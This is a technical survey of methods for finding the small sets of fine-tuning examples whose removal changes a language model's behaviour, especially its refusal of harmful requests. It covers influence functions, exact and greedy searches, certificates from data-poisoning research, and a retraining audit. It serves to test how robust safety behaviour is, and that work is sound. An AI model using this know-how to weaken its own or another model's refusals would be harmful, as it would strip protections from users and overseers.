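The failures also occurred in real data. In a study of gene activity in the mouse visual cortex, dropping 172 of 65,539 data points (0.26%) changed the sign of the association between two genes. The AMIP did not find a set that changed the sign, even when allowed to drop 656 points. In a sample of 340 house sales in Ames, Iowa, the estimated effect of pool area on price depended on three houses, and the AMIP did not find them either.

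The remedy that worked in all of these tests is a greedy search, which drops the most influential point, refits the model, recomputes every point's effect and repeats. In the example with 102 points, it first drops (100, 102). The line then falls slightly below (100, 98), which is now the only point keeping the slope up, so the search drops it next and the slope becomes −1. Huang and colleagues timed the methods on 75,000 simulated points with 50 predictors, and the greedy search took 76 seconds while the AMIP took 0.03. They also note that the sets the AMIP missed were plainly visible in a scatter plot, but this is little help with fine-tuning data because conversations can't each be plotted on two axes.

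*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows when ranking fails in linear regression. A point's leverage h, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the point's own outcome pulls the fitted line toward it. The exact effect of dropping one point is its first-order estimate divided by 1 − h, so the estimate is least accurate for the points with the highest leverage. Even after this correction, a group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' effects in two ways.

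In amplification, the group's effect is larger than the sum. If the data contain c identical copies of a point, dropping all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of dropping one. This ratio always exceeds c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. With two copies and h = 0.4975, about the leverage of each outlier in the example above, the ratio is 201.

Cancellation occurs when dropping either of two points alone moves the result in the desired direction, but dropping both moves it less than dropping only the one with the larger effect. Ranking points by their exact single-removal effects is safe if every pair has a cross-leverage of zero, meaning that neither point's outcome affects the fitted value at the other. Hu and colleagues show that one pair with nonzero cross-leverage can be enough to make the ranking fail.

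Greedy search handles cancellation better than amplification. Under cancellation, it provably finds the best pair of points to remove if that pair includes the most influential single point. If the best pair doesn't include that point, the search removes the wrong point first and can't put it back. This can happen under amplification, when a cluster of similar points matters more than the top-ranked single point.

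Hu and colleagues also compared one-shot ranking with greedy search on a logistic regression and on a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. Greedy search found more influential sets on average at every set size they tried. A neural network has no unique best fit, so they averaged over five networks trained with different seeds. But greedy search refits the model after every removal, so choosing 100 fine-tuning examples would take 100 training runs, or several hundred with repeated seeds.

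### Finding the exact worst set

An exact search for the most influential set is now possible for one class of regressions. *Finding Most Influential Sets* defines joint influence as a group effect larger than the sum of the single effects. A point is masked if it belongs to the most influential set of size k but at least k points outside that set have larger single effects. In the example with 102 points, the two outliers have joint influence, and the point (100, 98) is masked.

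The algorithm relies on the exact formula being a ratio of two sums. It gives each point the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², where η is a guess at the largest achievable effect. The second term raises the score of points whose removal would shrink the denominator. The algorithm selects the k points with the highest scores, computes the actual effect of dropping them, uses that as the new η, and repeats until the set stops changing.

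In the example, the search starts at η = 0 and selects (100, 102) and one ordinary point. Removing them lowers the slope by about 0.029. With η = 0.029, the second term adds roughly 295 to the score of each outlier and almost nothing to the scores of the other points. The next pass selects both outliers, and the search ends. On a million data points, with 100,000 to remove, the algorithm typically takes less than a fifth of a second.

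Konrad and Kuschnig applied their exact method to the seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues had studied. Dropping 15 households or fewer changed the sign of the estimated effect in every trial, and in two trials a single household was enough. Compared with these exact results, greedy search usually came close to the largest possible effect, even when it selected different households. The exception was the Mongolian trial, where the best set to remove for lowering the estimate changed abruptly at one size. Because greedy search cannot undo its earlier choices, it fell further behind the exact results as the sets grew.

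The algorithm is exact only when the target is a single regression coefficient or a prediction proportional to it. If the regression has control variables, the algorithm subtracts their estimated effects first and does not re-estimate them after the removal. A language model's behavior rate has no formula like the one for a regression coefficient.

### The Newton step and second-order corrections

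A more general correction is the Newton step. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i, T for the dropped set, H for the curvature of the total loss and H₋T for the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples. The two estimates of the new parameters are

Influence function: θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ
Newton step: θ̂ + H₋T⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

with both sums over the examples in T. The only difference is that the Newton step updates the curvature. In the example with 102 points, this replaces 20,100 with 100 and gives the right answer. For least squares the Newton step is always exact. For other losses it is still an approximation, because the curvature changes along the way to the new fit.

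*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) calculates how the errors grow in a logistic regression with normally distributed features. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of parameters and k the number of removals. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the Newton step's error for the worst set is (k² + kd)/n², while the gap between the Newton step and influence function estimates is (k² + k^½d^{3/2})/n². If d is much larger than k, the gap is about √(d/k) times the Newton step's error, so nearly all of the gap must come from error in the influence function. With 100 times as many parameters as removals, the influence function's error is about ten times as large as the Newton step's. If k is larger than d, both expressions are of order k²/n², and these rates no longer show an advantage for the Newton step.

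These results assume that k and d are both much smaller than √n. Fine-tuning is far outside that range, since even a small adapter can have more parameters than there are training examples. Searching with the Newton step also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new inverse for each candidate set, while an influence function uses one inverse of H for all of them.

One compromise, which needs less computation, is to take a separate Newton step for each example and add up the results. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, in their setting, this is almost as accurate as the full Newton step for the worst set. For large random sets it is less accurate, unless the analyst also multiplies the total by n/(n − k). Adding up exact single effects fails badly in the example with 102 points because that data contains a distant clump of near-duplicates, which normally distributed features like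 those in their setting don't produce. Whether the method is safe therefore depends on how much the influential examples resemble one another.

Simple sums appear to work reasonably well for many groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained a logistic regression without each group. The summed influences usually understated the effect of removing a group but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. However, the researchers constructed cases in which this relationship breaks down, and could not fully explain why it held so well in real data.

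A high correlation over many groups is weaker evidence that a method can find the worst set, because that search depends on getting the most extreme group right. Hu and colleagues raise a related concern about the linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark for training data attribution. The benchmark assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its examples' effects, so a method may score well by making the same assumption.

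Another option is to keep the original curvature and add a second-order term for interactions between the dropped examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, found that this improved the estimates for linear models, especially for large groups. It would not be enough in the example with 102 points, where the second-order term only doubles an estimate that is too small by a factor of 201. For deep neural networks, Basu and colleagues found that neither the first-order nor the second-order method estimated group effects well.

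### Proving that no small set exists

Failing to find a damaging set, even with a good search, does not prove that a result is robust. Researchers have sometimes treated AMIP results as such proof. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) discusses a study of incarceration in the American South, which reported that reversing its result would require dropping at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins found a set of less than 6% that reversed it.

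A proof has to give a lower bound on the number of removals needed to change the sign. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can quickly find the exact minimum for every dataset when there are many predictors. Particular datasets can be easier, and Freund and Hopkins computed the exact minimum for all seven microcredit trials, each of which compares one outcome between a treated and an untreated group. But for many real regressions with more than two or three predictors, their methods could not rule out that removing a very small set would change the sign.

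Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, extended such proofs to regressions with hundreds of predictors. Their algorithms bound the first-order and higher-order effects of a removal separately, and the resulting certificate holds for any dataset. One of the algorithms handles categories such as country or region, where dropping every member of a small category leaves its coefficient undefined. The table compares some of the certificates with the smallest sets previously found by search.

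| Regression | Data points | Predictors | Certified minimum | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures in dictatorships | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |
| Progresa, non-poor, period 8 | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Progresa, poor, period 10 | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon, health not poor | 23,361 | 18 | 40 | 149 |

The true minimum lies between the last two columns. For non-poor households in period 8, the two columns are equal, so changing the sign takes exactly five removals. For poor households in period 10, the certificate covers 1.7% of the sample, which proves that removing any 1% of the data cannot reverse the effect. The Oregon certificate covers less than 0.2%, so the minimum there remains quite uncertain.

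The algorithms apply only to least squares and to instrumental-variables regression, a related method for estimating causal effects. On an ordinary processor core, they are limited to about 30,000 data points and 1,000 predictors, mainly because they store several tables with a row and a column for every data point. They can't be used for fine-tuning, since even a small LoRA adapter has far more than 1,000 parameters and its training loss isn't a least-squares problem.

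Certificates for neural networks come from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes how to calculate an interval for each weight that contains every value training could produce under a specified kind of tampering. If a property holds for every combination of weights within these intervals, no such attack can remove it. The guarantee covers deletion only if the specified tampering includes deletion. It is also conservative, because the intervals contain many combinations of weights that no training run would reach. No useful removal certificate appears to exist for a fine-tuned language model with billions of weights, so claims that such a model is robust have to rest on failed searches for a small set of examples whose removal changes its behavior.

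### Flipping one prediction

Machine learning researchers have mostly studied a smaller version of the removal question, which is how many training examples must be removed to change a classifier's answer on a single input. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) examined this for logistic regression text classifiers in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. Their basic algorithm works like the AMIP, with the predicted probability as φ, and adds examples to the removal set until the estimated probability crosses the classification threshold.

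An improved version updates the parameters as if the set were gone, recomputes the influences with a Newton step, and looks for a smaller set within the first. For movie reviews, with word counts as features, this cut the average set from 247 examples to 151. Some sets were much smaller. In one case, the classifier had labeled a favorable review negative, and removing a single training example, an unfavorable review that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the label.

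Success varied greatly with the task. Removal and retraining flipped the prediction for 91% of test tweets when the features were word counts, but for only 8% of student essays when the features came from the language model BERT. For most essays the algorithm found no set to try, so the low figure doesn't show that those predictions were robust. Yang and colleagues also found that a confident prediction could depend on few examples, so a model's predicted probability can't replace the removal test.

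Changing labels, like rewriting answers, is a stronger intervention than removing examples. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that flipping a prediction usually took fewer examples by relabeling than by removal. They write in the abstract that relabeling under 2% of the training data can always flip a prediction, but when they retrained, the prediction flipped for only 39% to 87% of test inputs, depending on the dataset and features.

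They also deliberately corrupted some of the training labels. As the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 30%, the sets needed to flip a prediction became clearly smaller, although test accuracy hardly fell. Test accuracy can therefore fail to show that a model has become more fragile.

A behavior rate is harder to move than a single prediction because it averages over many prompts. Each prompt may have its own small set of critical training examples, and if those sets barely overlap, removing any one of them will leave the rate almost unchanged. A large drop requires removing a set that affects many prompts, so the influence calculation has to target the rate, or a smooth stand-in for it, rather than individual responses.

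## Estimating influence in a fine-tuned language model

An influence score is a derivative, so it requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights. A refusal rate doesn't change smoothly. If a model always outputs its most probable next token, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every response the same but occasionally turns a refusal into an answer, so the rate is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Researchers therefore replace the rate with a smooth behavior function φ, and hope that the fine-tuning examples that most affect φ also most affect the rate.

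### Choosing a behavior function

One option is the probability that the model writes certain target responses. To study abstention, Luo and colleagues took 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, paired each with a response that declines, and used the mean log-likelihood

φ = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ log p(yⱼₜ | xⱼ, earlier tokens of yⱼ),

where M is the number of questions and Tⱼ is the number of tokens in the j-th response. One question asks how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, and its target response pleads insufficient information.

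This function takes little compute because it needs no sampling, but it measures only particular wordings, so a model that abstains in other words may get a low value. Each token's probability is also conditioned on the earlier tokens of the target, so φ can rise because the model has become better at continuing an abstention, even if it would never generate the opening tokens itself.

A shorter target phrase captures even less of a behavior. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fitted a linear model to predict this log-probability from the model's internal features, then looked for the cutoff that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. For harmful prompts the cutoff was about −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion,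 so the model must usually have started its refusals with other words.

Another option is to score what the model actually writes. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten completions for each of 44 open-ended questions and had another language model rate each completion from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They subtracted the question's average rating and used the result to weight the gradients:

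∇φ ≈ Σₖ (sₖ − s̄) ∇ log p(yₖ | x),

where sₖ is the rating of completion yₖ and s̄ is the average. Suppose three completions get a 1 and seven get an 8. The average is 5.9, so the misaligned completions get a weight of −4.9 and the aligned ones 2.1. Subtracting the average cancels whatever the ten have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. Reinforcement learning uses the same device to get a gradient from a reward that has no derivative of its own.

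Of these functions, the judge-weighted gradient is the closest to a behavior rate. Any mistakes the judge makes affect it, and it can't reflect behavior that is absent from the samples. If all ten completions for a question get the same rating, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing. A behavior that occurs 1% of the time would appear in fewer than one in ten sets of ten completions.

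A probe avoids both target wordings and judges. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, defined φ as the model's activation along a direction v that tracks a concept, such as "evil":

φ = vᵀ a(x),

where a(x) is the activation at one layer on the test input x. They compared this with ordinary influence functions on a response that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity verification and privacy law. The training data that ordinary influence functions ranked highest concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With the probe, the top-ranked data concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

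A probe may track something that doesn't control the behavior. Cao and colleagues' probes, for example, still separated harmful from harmless requests in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. Influence scores computed for such a probe would identify the examples that help the model recognize harm, which may not be the examples that make it refuse.

With any of these functions, a training example can also get a high score because it shares a feature with the query that merely tends to accompany the property of interest. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on pretraining data, describes this problem. For example, prompts that test refusal are also about weapons and fraud, so a high score may reflect the topic.

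### Approximating the inverse Hessian

With φ chosen, the influence score of training example z has the same form as in a regression:

ψ(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the loss on the example, H (the Hessian) is the curvature of the total training loss, and both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Deleting the examples with the highest scores should lower φ the most. The difficulty is H, which has a row and a column for every trained weight. One 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its share of H alone has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

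EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the inverse practical to compute by using the structure of a layer's gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product g·aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. EK-FAC treats a and g as independent, so it needs only the average of aaᵀ and the average of ggᵀ. For the weight matrix above, these two averages have 33.6 million entries in total. The method also ignores curvature that links one layer to another.

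Applying the inverse then takes three steps:

1. Rotate the gradient into the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of the two tables.
2. Divide each coordinate by the curvature in that direction plus a small constant, called damping.
3. Rotate the result back.

The "eigenvalue correction" changes the curvature values used in the division. EK-FAC measures the average squared gradient along each direction instead of inferring the curvature from the two tables. One example's gradient can move the weights much further where the curvature is low than where it is high, because high curvature means the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place.

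In 2023, a team led by Roger Grosse used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Most studies make further approximations. Kowal and colleagues estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples and used only the attention layers. When they kept only every fifth or sixth layer, the scores usually correlated above 0.9 with those from all the layers, but on datasets of medical advice and math mistakes the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

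Restricting the calculation to LoRA weights reduces it further. This loses no accuracy if fine-tuning trained only an adapter, because the other weights did not change, but it leaves out most of what changed in a fully fine-tuned model. The reduction is large but not sufficient, since the curvature matrix for a rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix still has 17 billion entries.

Random projection shrinks the gradients. Paulo and colleagues multiplied each module's adapter gradient by a random matrix that reduced it to 256 numbers. Such a projection roughly preserves the angles between vectors. With 256 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two nearly perpendicular gradients is off by about 0.06 on average, and errors from different modules partly cancel. Errors this small matter little for finding the extreme examples, but they can change the order of examples with similar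 scores.

The most drastic shortcut is gradient cosine similarity, which drops H altogether and compares only directions:

cos(∇φ, ∇L(z)) = ∇φᵀ∇L(z) / (‖∇φ‖ ‖∇L(z)‖).

A higher value means that the example pushes the loss and φ in the same direction, so one must reverse its sign before comparing it with ψ. Paulo and colleagues found that rankings from this method were only slightly worse than those from EK-FAC when they filtered the data and retrained.

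Cosine similarity departs from the definition of influence because it divides by the gradient's length. An example with a large gradient changes the weights more, so deleting it should matter more. The AMIP adds up influence scores to predict the size of a change, and cosines can't be added up this way because they have no units. They can help identify which examples to delete, but they can't be used to predict how far the refusal rate will fall.

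Without normalization, a few examples with very large gradients can fill the top of every ranking. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how models learn grammar, divides by the training gradient's length for this reason, even though it also uses EK-FAC. But when Habibi and colleagues tried this correction, the normalized scores had a correlation of −0.80 with the raw ones, and the expected order of refusal examples and harmless examples reversed. Their score measures changes in a linear model of refusal, so the reversal may not carry over to ordinary influence functions.

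All of these shortcuts still require computing a separate gradient for every training example. *Influcoder* (2026) proposes training a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings that LoRA gradients give for part of a large dataset, then using the encoder to score the rest.

### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Probes allow a much cheaper score, and Kowal and colleagues derived it from the influence formula by successive approximations. Let J_x be the matrix of derivatives of the probed layer's activation with respect to the weights on a test prompt x, and J_z the same matrix for training example z. Let g now stand for the gradient of the training loss with respect to that activation. By the chain rule, ∇φ = J_xᵀv and ∇L(z) = J_zᵀg, so the score is

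ψ(z) = −vᵀ J_x H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g.

Replacing H with the identity matrix gives

ψ(z) ≈ −vᵀ M g, where M = J_x J_zᵀ.

This treats the training loss as equally curved in every direction. The matrix M describes how far a weight update from the training example carries over to the test prompt. Replacing M with the identity as well gives

ψ(z) ≈ −vᵀ g.

The formula no longer includes the test prompt, so each training example has the same score for every test prompt. This assumes that everything the model learns along v from an example carries over in full to every test prompt.

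The vector −g is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activation on the training answer y and the activation on the answer y′ that the model gives before fine-tuning:

ψ(z) ≈ vᵀ [a(z, y) − a(z, y′)].

This is projection difference, a method that other researchers had already proposed for finding data that would shift a model's personality. Dropping the model's own answer leaves a plain dot product, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter:

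ψ(z) ≈ vᵀ a(z, y).

The two low-compute scores can rank examples in opposite orders. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3 on the "evil" direction, and so does the model's own answer. Another training answer has a projection of 1, while the model's own answer has −1. Vector Filter uses only the training answer's projection, so it ranks the first example higher, 3 to 1. Projection difference subtracts the model's own projection and ranks the second higher, 2 to 0, because the first would teach the model nothing new.

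Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | – |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4× |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. At these rates, scoring the 1.94 million supervised examples from the Olmo project would take about 26 days with influence functions and 31 hours with Vector Filter.

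The derivation shows what the low-compute methods have in common with influence functions, but it doesn't bound the error of any step. Replacing M with the identity is the hardest step to justify, because it assumes what carries over from one kind of prompt to another, and whether training on faulty arithmetic makes a model more malicious in conversation depends entirely on that. Kowal and colleagues found that Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the dataset of math mistakes but did well when the training data resembled the test.

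### What fine-tuning does to the assumptions

The influence formula relies on three conditions that hold for a regression: there is one best fit, the software finds it, and the order of the rows makes no difference. Fine-tuning a language model satisfies none of these conditions.

Many settings of the weights fit the fine-tuning data about equally well, so the curvature is zero or negative in some directions and the curvature matrix H has no usable inverse. Damping fixes this by replacing H with H + λI, where λ is a small positive number. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that damping cancels the benefit of using H. When H has low rank, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the score reduces to a dot product of two gradients. This approximation holds in most directions but fails in the few with large curvature, where training gradients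 tend to lie. The argument is therefore a reason to expect curvature to add little, but it doesn't prove that curvature adds nothing.

Damping also changes what the score estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* notes that influence functions for a neural network approximate the proximal Bregman response. This is the result of starting from the trained model and changing one example's weight in the loss, with a penalty for moving far from the trained parameters or from the model's current predictions. The effect of removing the example depends instead on a model that never saw it, and that model may have very different parameters.

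**Training stops before it converges.** The formula holds only where the gradients from all the data points sum to zero. Paulo and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues each trained for a single pass through the data, which is common in fine-tuning but doesn't guarantee this condition. If it isn't met, the scores depend on when training stopped. Li and colleagues computed the scores at successive checkpoints and found that the scores' accuracy at finding relevant training data was low and unstable. The weights also kept changing after the model's performance had leveled off.

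**The response to removal isn't smooth enough.** Deleting hundreds of examples at once may take the linear approximation well beyond the range where it is accurate. Even if the prediction for φ is right, the rate may not change in proportion to φ. Raising the probability of a refusal from one in a trillion to one in a billion changes nothing a user would notice, while raising it from 45% to 55% changes the model's most likely answer.

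Li and colleagues raise the more basic concern that changes in parameters may not reliably reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This comparison uses only the length of the change, while an influence score also uses its direction, through ∇φ, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects. The result is a good reason not to measure influence by distance, but it isn't evidence against the formula.

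**The order of the data matters.** The learning rate in Paulo and colleagues' runs rose briefly and then fell to zero, so an example in the last batch barely changed the weights. The formula does not account for this, so it would give the same score to an identical example from the middle of training. Removing one example also shifts the later batches, so part of any score depends on the particular run. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different seeds, the influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for this randomness by defining influence as a hypothesis test. Its experiments include fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on instruction data with planted biased examples about Joe Biden or abortion.

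A correlation of 0.8 is high enough for the extremes of a ranking to be mostly stable, but too low for a single run to reliably identify the exact 100 most influential examples out of 10,000. Averaging scores over several runs should help, but it requires more training.

### Whether influence functions work on language models

The best-known negative result, now two years old, comes from Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with about 230 ordinary ones, then tested whether each method, given a harmful response from the model, ranked one of the harmful examples first. Three gradient-based methods did so 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the time. A method that used no gradients, and instead compared the model's internal activations on the response and each training example, did so 97.7% of the time. For a response about insider trading, one gradient-based method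 ranked a text about recycling paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

Choosing at random would have succeeded 8% of the time, so two of the methods were much worse than chance. Something other than relevance must have pushed ordinary examples to the top. Gradient length is a plausible cause, because none of the three methods normalized it. Later results from the same group fit this explanation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) again planted harmful examples in ordinary data and measured the share of the ten top-ranked examples that were harmful. On three models, this share was at most 3.5% for standard influence functions and 90% to 98% for LESS, which compares adapter gradients by cosine similarity.

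The paper's own method, RepT, reached at least 99% by taking gradients with respect to activations instead of weights. It represents each example by the activation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response, and compares examples by cosine similarity. An activation has a few thousand dimensions while the weights number in the billions, so the signal is less diluted.

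The choice of layers also matters. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, note that the 2024 tests averaged scores over all layers. They put wrong labels into language classification datasets, removed the 30% of examples scored as most harmful to accuracy, and retrained with ten seeds. Attention layers in the early to middle part of the network usually gave the best results, and the output layer usually gave the worst. On Mistral 7B, the gap in accuracy was 10% to 15%. Choosing the worst examples by a vote across layers often worked better than averaging the scores, although it made cosine similarity less accurate. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, no combination of method and layer beat random removal.

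The broadest comparison is the benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). One of its tasks places fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measures how well a method ranks the unsafe ones first. A harder version adds safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. The first four methods used Llama-3.1-8B.

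| Method | Ordinary data | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on a model of this size. On Llama-3.2-1B, its score fell from 0.609 to 0.334 when they added the look-alikes. This weakness is serious for studying refusal, because the examples that teach a model to refuse and those that teach it to comply often have nearly the same prompts. No method was best on every task, and gradient methods did better at tracing facts to their source. After Jiao and colleagues altered names in the training texts so that matching words no longer revealed which texts were relevant, gradient cosine similarity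 found more of the relevant texts than keyword search did on all three models.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a method can find examples of a known kind, not whether deleting the chosen examples changes the model. A method can be good at one task and poor at the other. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and tried to separate them. WildGuard had a 99.98% chance of ranking a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC scores changed the retrained model's behavior at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Some bad advice apparently affects the model much more than the rest, and a method can detect bad advice perfectly without identifying which examples have the most effect.

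Evidence on removal is divided. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores predicted which harmful examples mattered most. Luo and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores did not reliably predict even whether abstention would rise or fall after they deleted examples or doubled their weight. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a dataset made up entirely of bad advice, while Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a general-purpose one, where a small effect is harder to distinguish from noise. As of late 2026, influence functions seem able to find useful candidates for removal in fine-tuning data, especially with normalized gradients and well-chosen layers, but their predictions of what removal will do seem too unreliable to trust.

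### Probes, judges and classifiers as selectors

If the scores are used only to pick candidates, methods that need less compute can also do this. Luo and colleagues tried using a probe, selecting examples by their projection on a direction that tracks whether a question is unanswerable. The examples that EK-FAC ranked at either extreme had above-average projections, but not the highest ones. Both selections worked about equally well when the researchers rewrote the answers to discourage abstention, but the probe's selection did much worse when they rewrote them to encourage it, probably because many of those answers already abstained. A developer looking for examples to delete may want the ones that already abstain.

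A text classifier or a language model acting as judge needs no access to the fine-tuned model. WildGuard labeled every example of Paulo and colleagues' bad advice unsafe, so its labels could not rank the examples, but the probabilities behind the labels still helped identify which ones mattered. The researchers also had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Overconfident and plainly wrong answers tended to have higher influence scores, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed the retrained models less than selecting them by influence did.

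A judge that reads only the text must give a training example the same rating for every model, but the example's influence varies between models. For bad automotive advice, correlations between different models' influence scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. A judge also has to be told what to look for. If asked for examples that teach refusal, it will pick out refusals and miss a set of ordinary-looking conversations that happens to support the same behavior. It also doesn't account for redundancy, so it may select 100 refusals from a dataset that contains 5,000 others just like them.

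These limits matter less because the developer tests the selector's choices by retraining. A large drop in refusal after retraining is evidence of fragility regardless of how the deleted examples were chosen, so it makes sense to select candidate sets with gradients, a probe and a judge, and retrain without each set. The largest of several noisy drops will tend to overstate the true effect, so the set that produced it needs new retraining runs to estimate its effect.

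## Testing a candidate set by retraining

Once a developer can score examples, the next step is to test the highest-ranked ones by retraining. For the model from the opening example, which learned from 10,000 examples and refuses 90% of harmful requests, a full audit could go as follows:

1. Fix the claim before computing any scores. Here, the claim is that the model refuses at least 80% of a fixed set of harmful test prompts, and the removal budget is 1% of the data, or 100 examples.
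2. Train on the full data with several seeds to learn the average refusal rate and how much it varies.
3. Score every training example, using prompts that are not in the test.
4. Delete the 100 examples whose removal should lower the rate most, and retrain from the same pretrained model with several seeds.
5. Delete 100 random examples and retrain, drawing a new random set for each run.
6. If the targeted deletion takes the average rate below 80% and the random deletions don't, repeat steps 4 and 5 with smaller sets until the rate stays above 80%.

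The smallest share of the fine-tuning data whose removal still takes the rate below 80% is an estimated upper limit on the perturbation-inducing proportion. The developer has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always pick one that the model passes.

Step 5 is needed because even a random deletion can change a model's behavior. When Luo and colleagues deleted a random 2.5% of a model's fine-tuning data, its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, rose from 0.52 to 0.60. If they had seen this change after a targeted deletion and had no control, they might have attributed it to removing the chosen examples.

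Step 6 can take many runs. A binary search over set sizes would save some, but it relies on larger deletions having larger effects. This is true of the worst possible sets, since a budget of 100 examples also allows every deletion of 50, but it may not be true of sets chosen by imperfect scores. Luo and colleagues deleted 1.25%, 2.5% and 5% of the data and found no consistent relationship between the amount deleted and the effect. Testing a fixed list of sizes is therefore safer.

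The audit takes 44 training runs, with four targeted and four random runs at each of five sizes and four runs on the full data. Cao and colleagues report that training an adapter for a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,600 examples and generating the test answers took about half an hour on one GPU. At that rate, the audit would take about 22 GPU-hours. Doing 44 full fine-tuning runs on nearly two million examples would take far more compute, so an audit at that scale might have to test only one or two sizes.

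### Why one retraining run is weak evidence

In a regression, one refit is enough to confirm a reversal, because the same data always give the same coefficients and any change must come from the deleted rows. A developer can make fine-tuning repeatable too, by fixing the seed and every other source of randomness. The change after a deletion is then exact for that seed, but it may have little to do with what the model learned from the deleted examples. Deleting any 100 examples moves later examples into earlier batches and changes the path the weights take during training, much as a new seed would. An audit should therefore measure how deletion changes the behavior's average rate over seeds, and a single run is a noisy estimate of that average.

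In November 2026, Cao and colleagues reported how much compliance with harmful requests varied between seeds. Across the 40 combinations of model and dataset that they trained with adapters, the median gap was 5 points and the largest was 26. In full fine-tuning, one combination had a gap of 31 points. The 26-point gap came from Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, where three runs complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of harmful requests. A developer who got 10% from the full data and 36% after deleting 100 examples could easily conclude that those examples had preserved the model's refusals, even though a change of seed could explain the difference.

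Cao and colleagues also set a threshold like the one in an audit, counting refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. In 4 of the 40 combinations, the rise met this threshold with some seeds but not others.

The amount of noise depends on the setup. In the paper's results for individual runs, the median gap was about 7 points for the three general instruction datasets but only 1 point for math word problems and medical exam questions. Most models fine-tuned on the math or medical data still refused nearly every harmful request. An audit therefore has to measure the noise in its own setup. Some of the spread may also come from the data, since the paper does not specify whether the seed also changed which 1,600 examples each run used.

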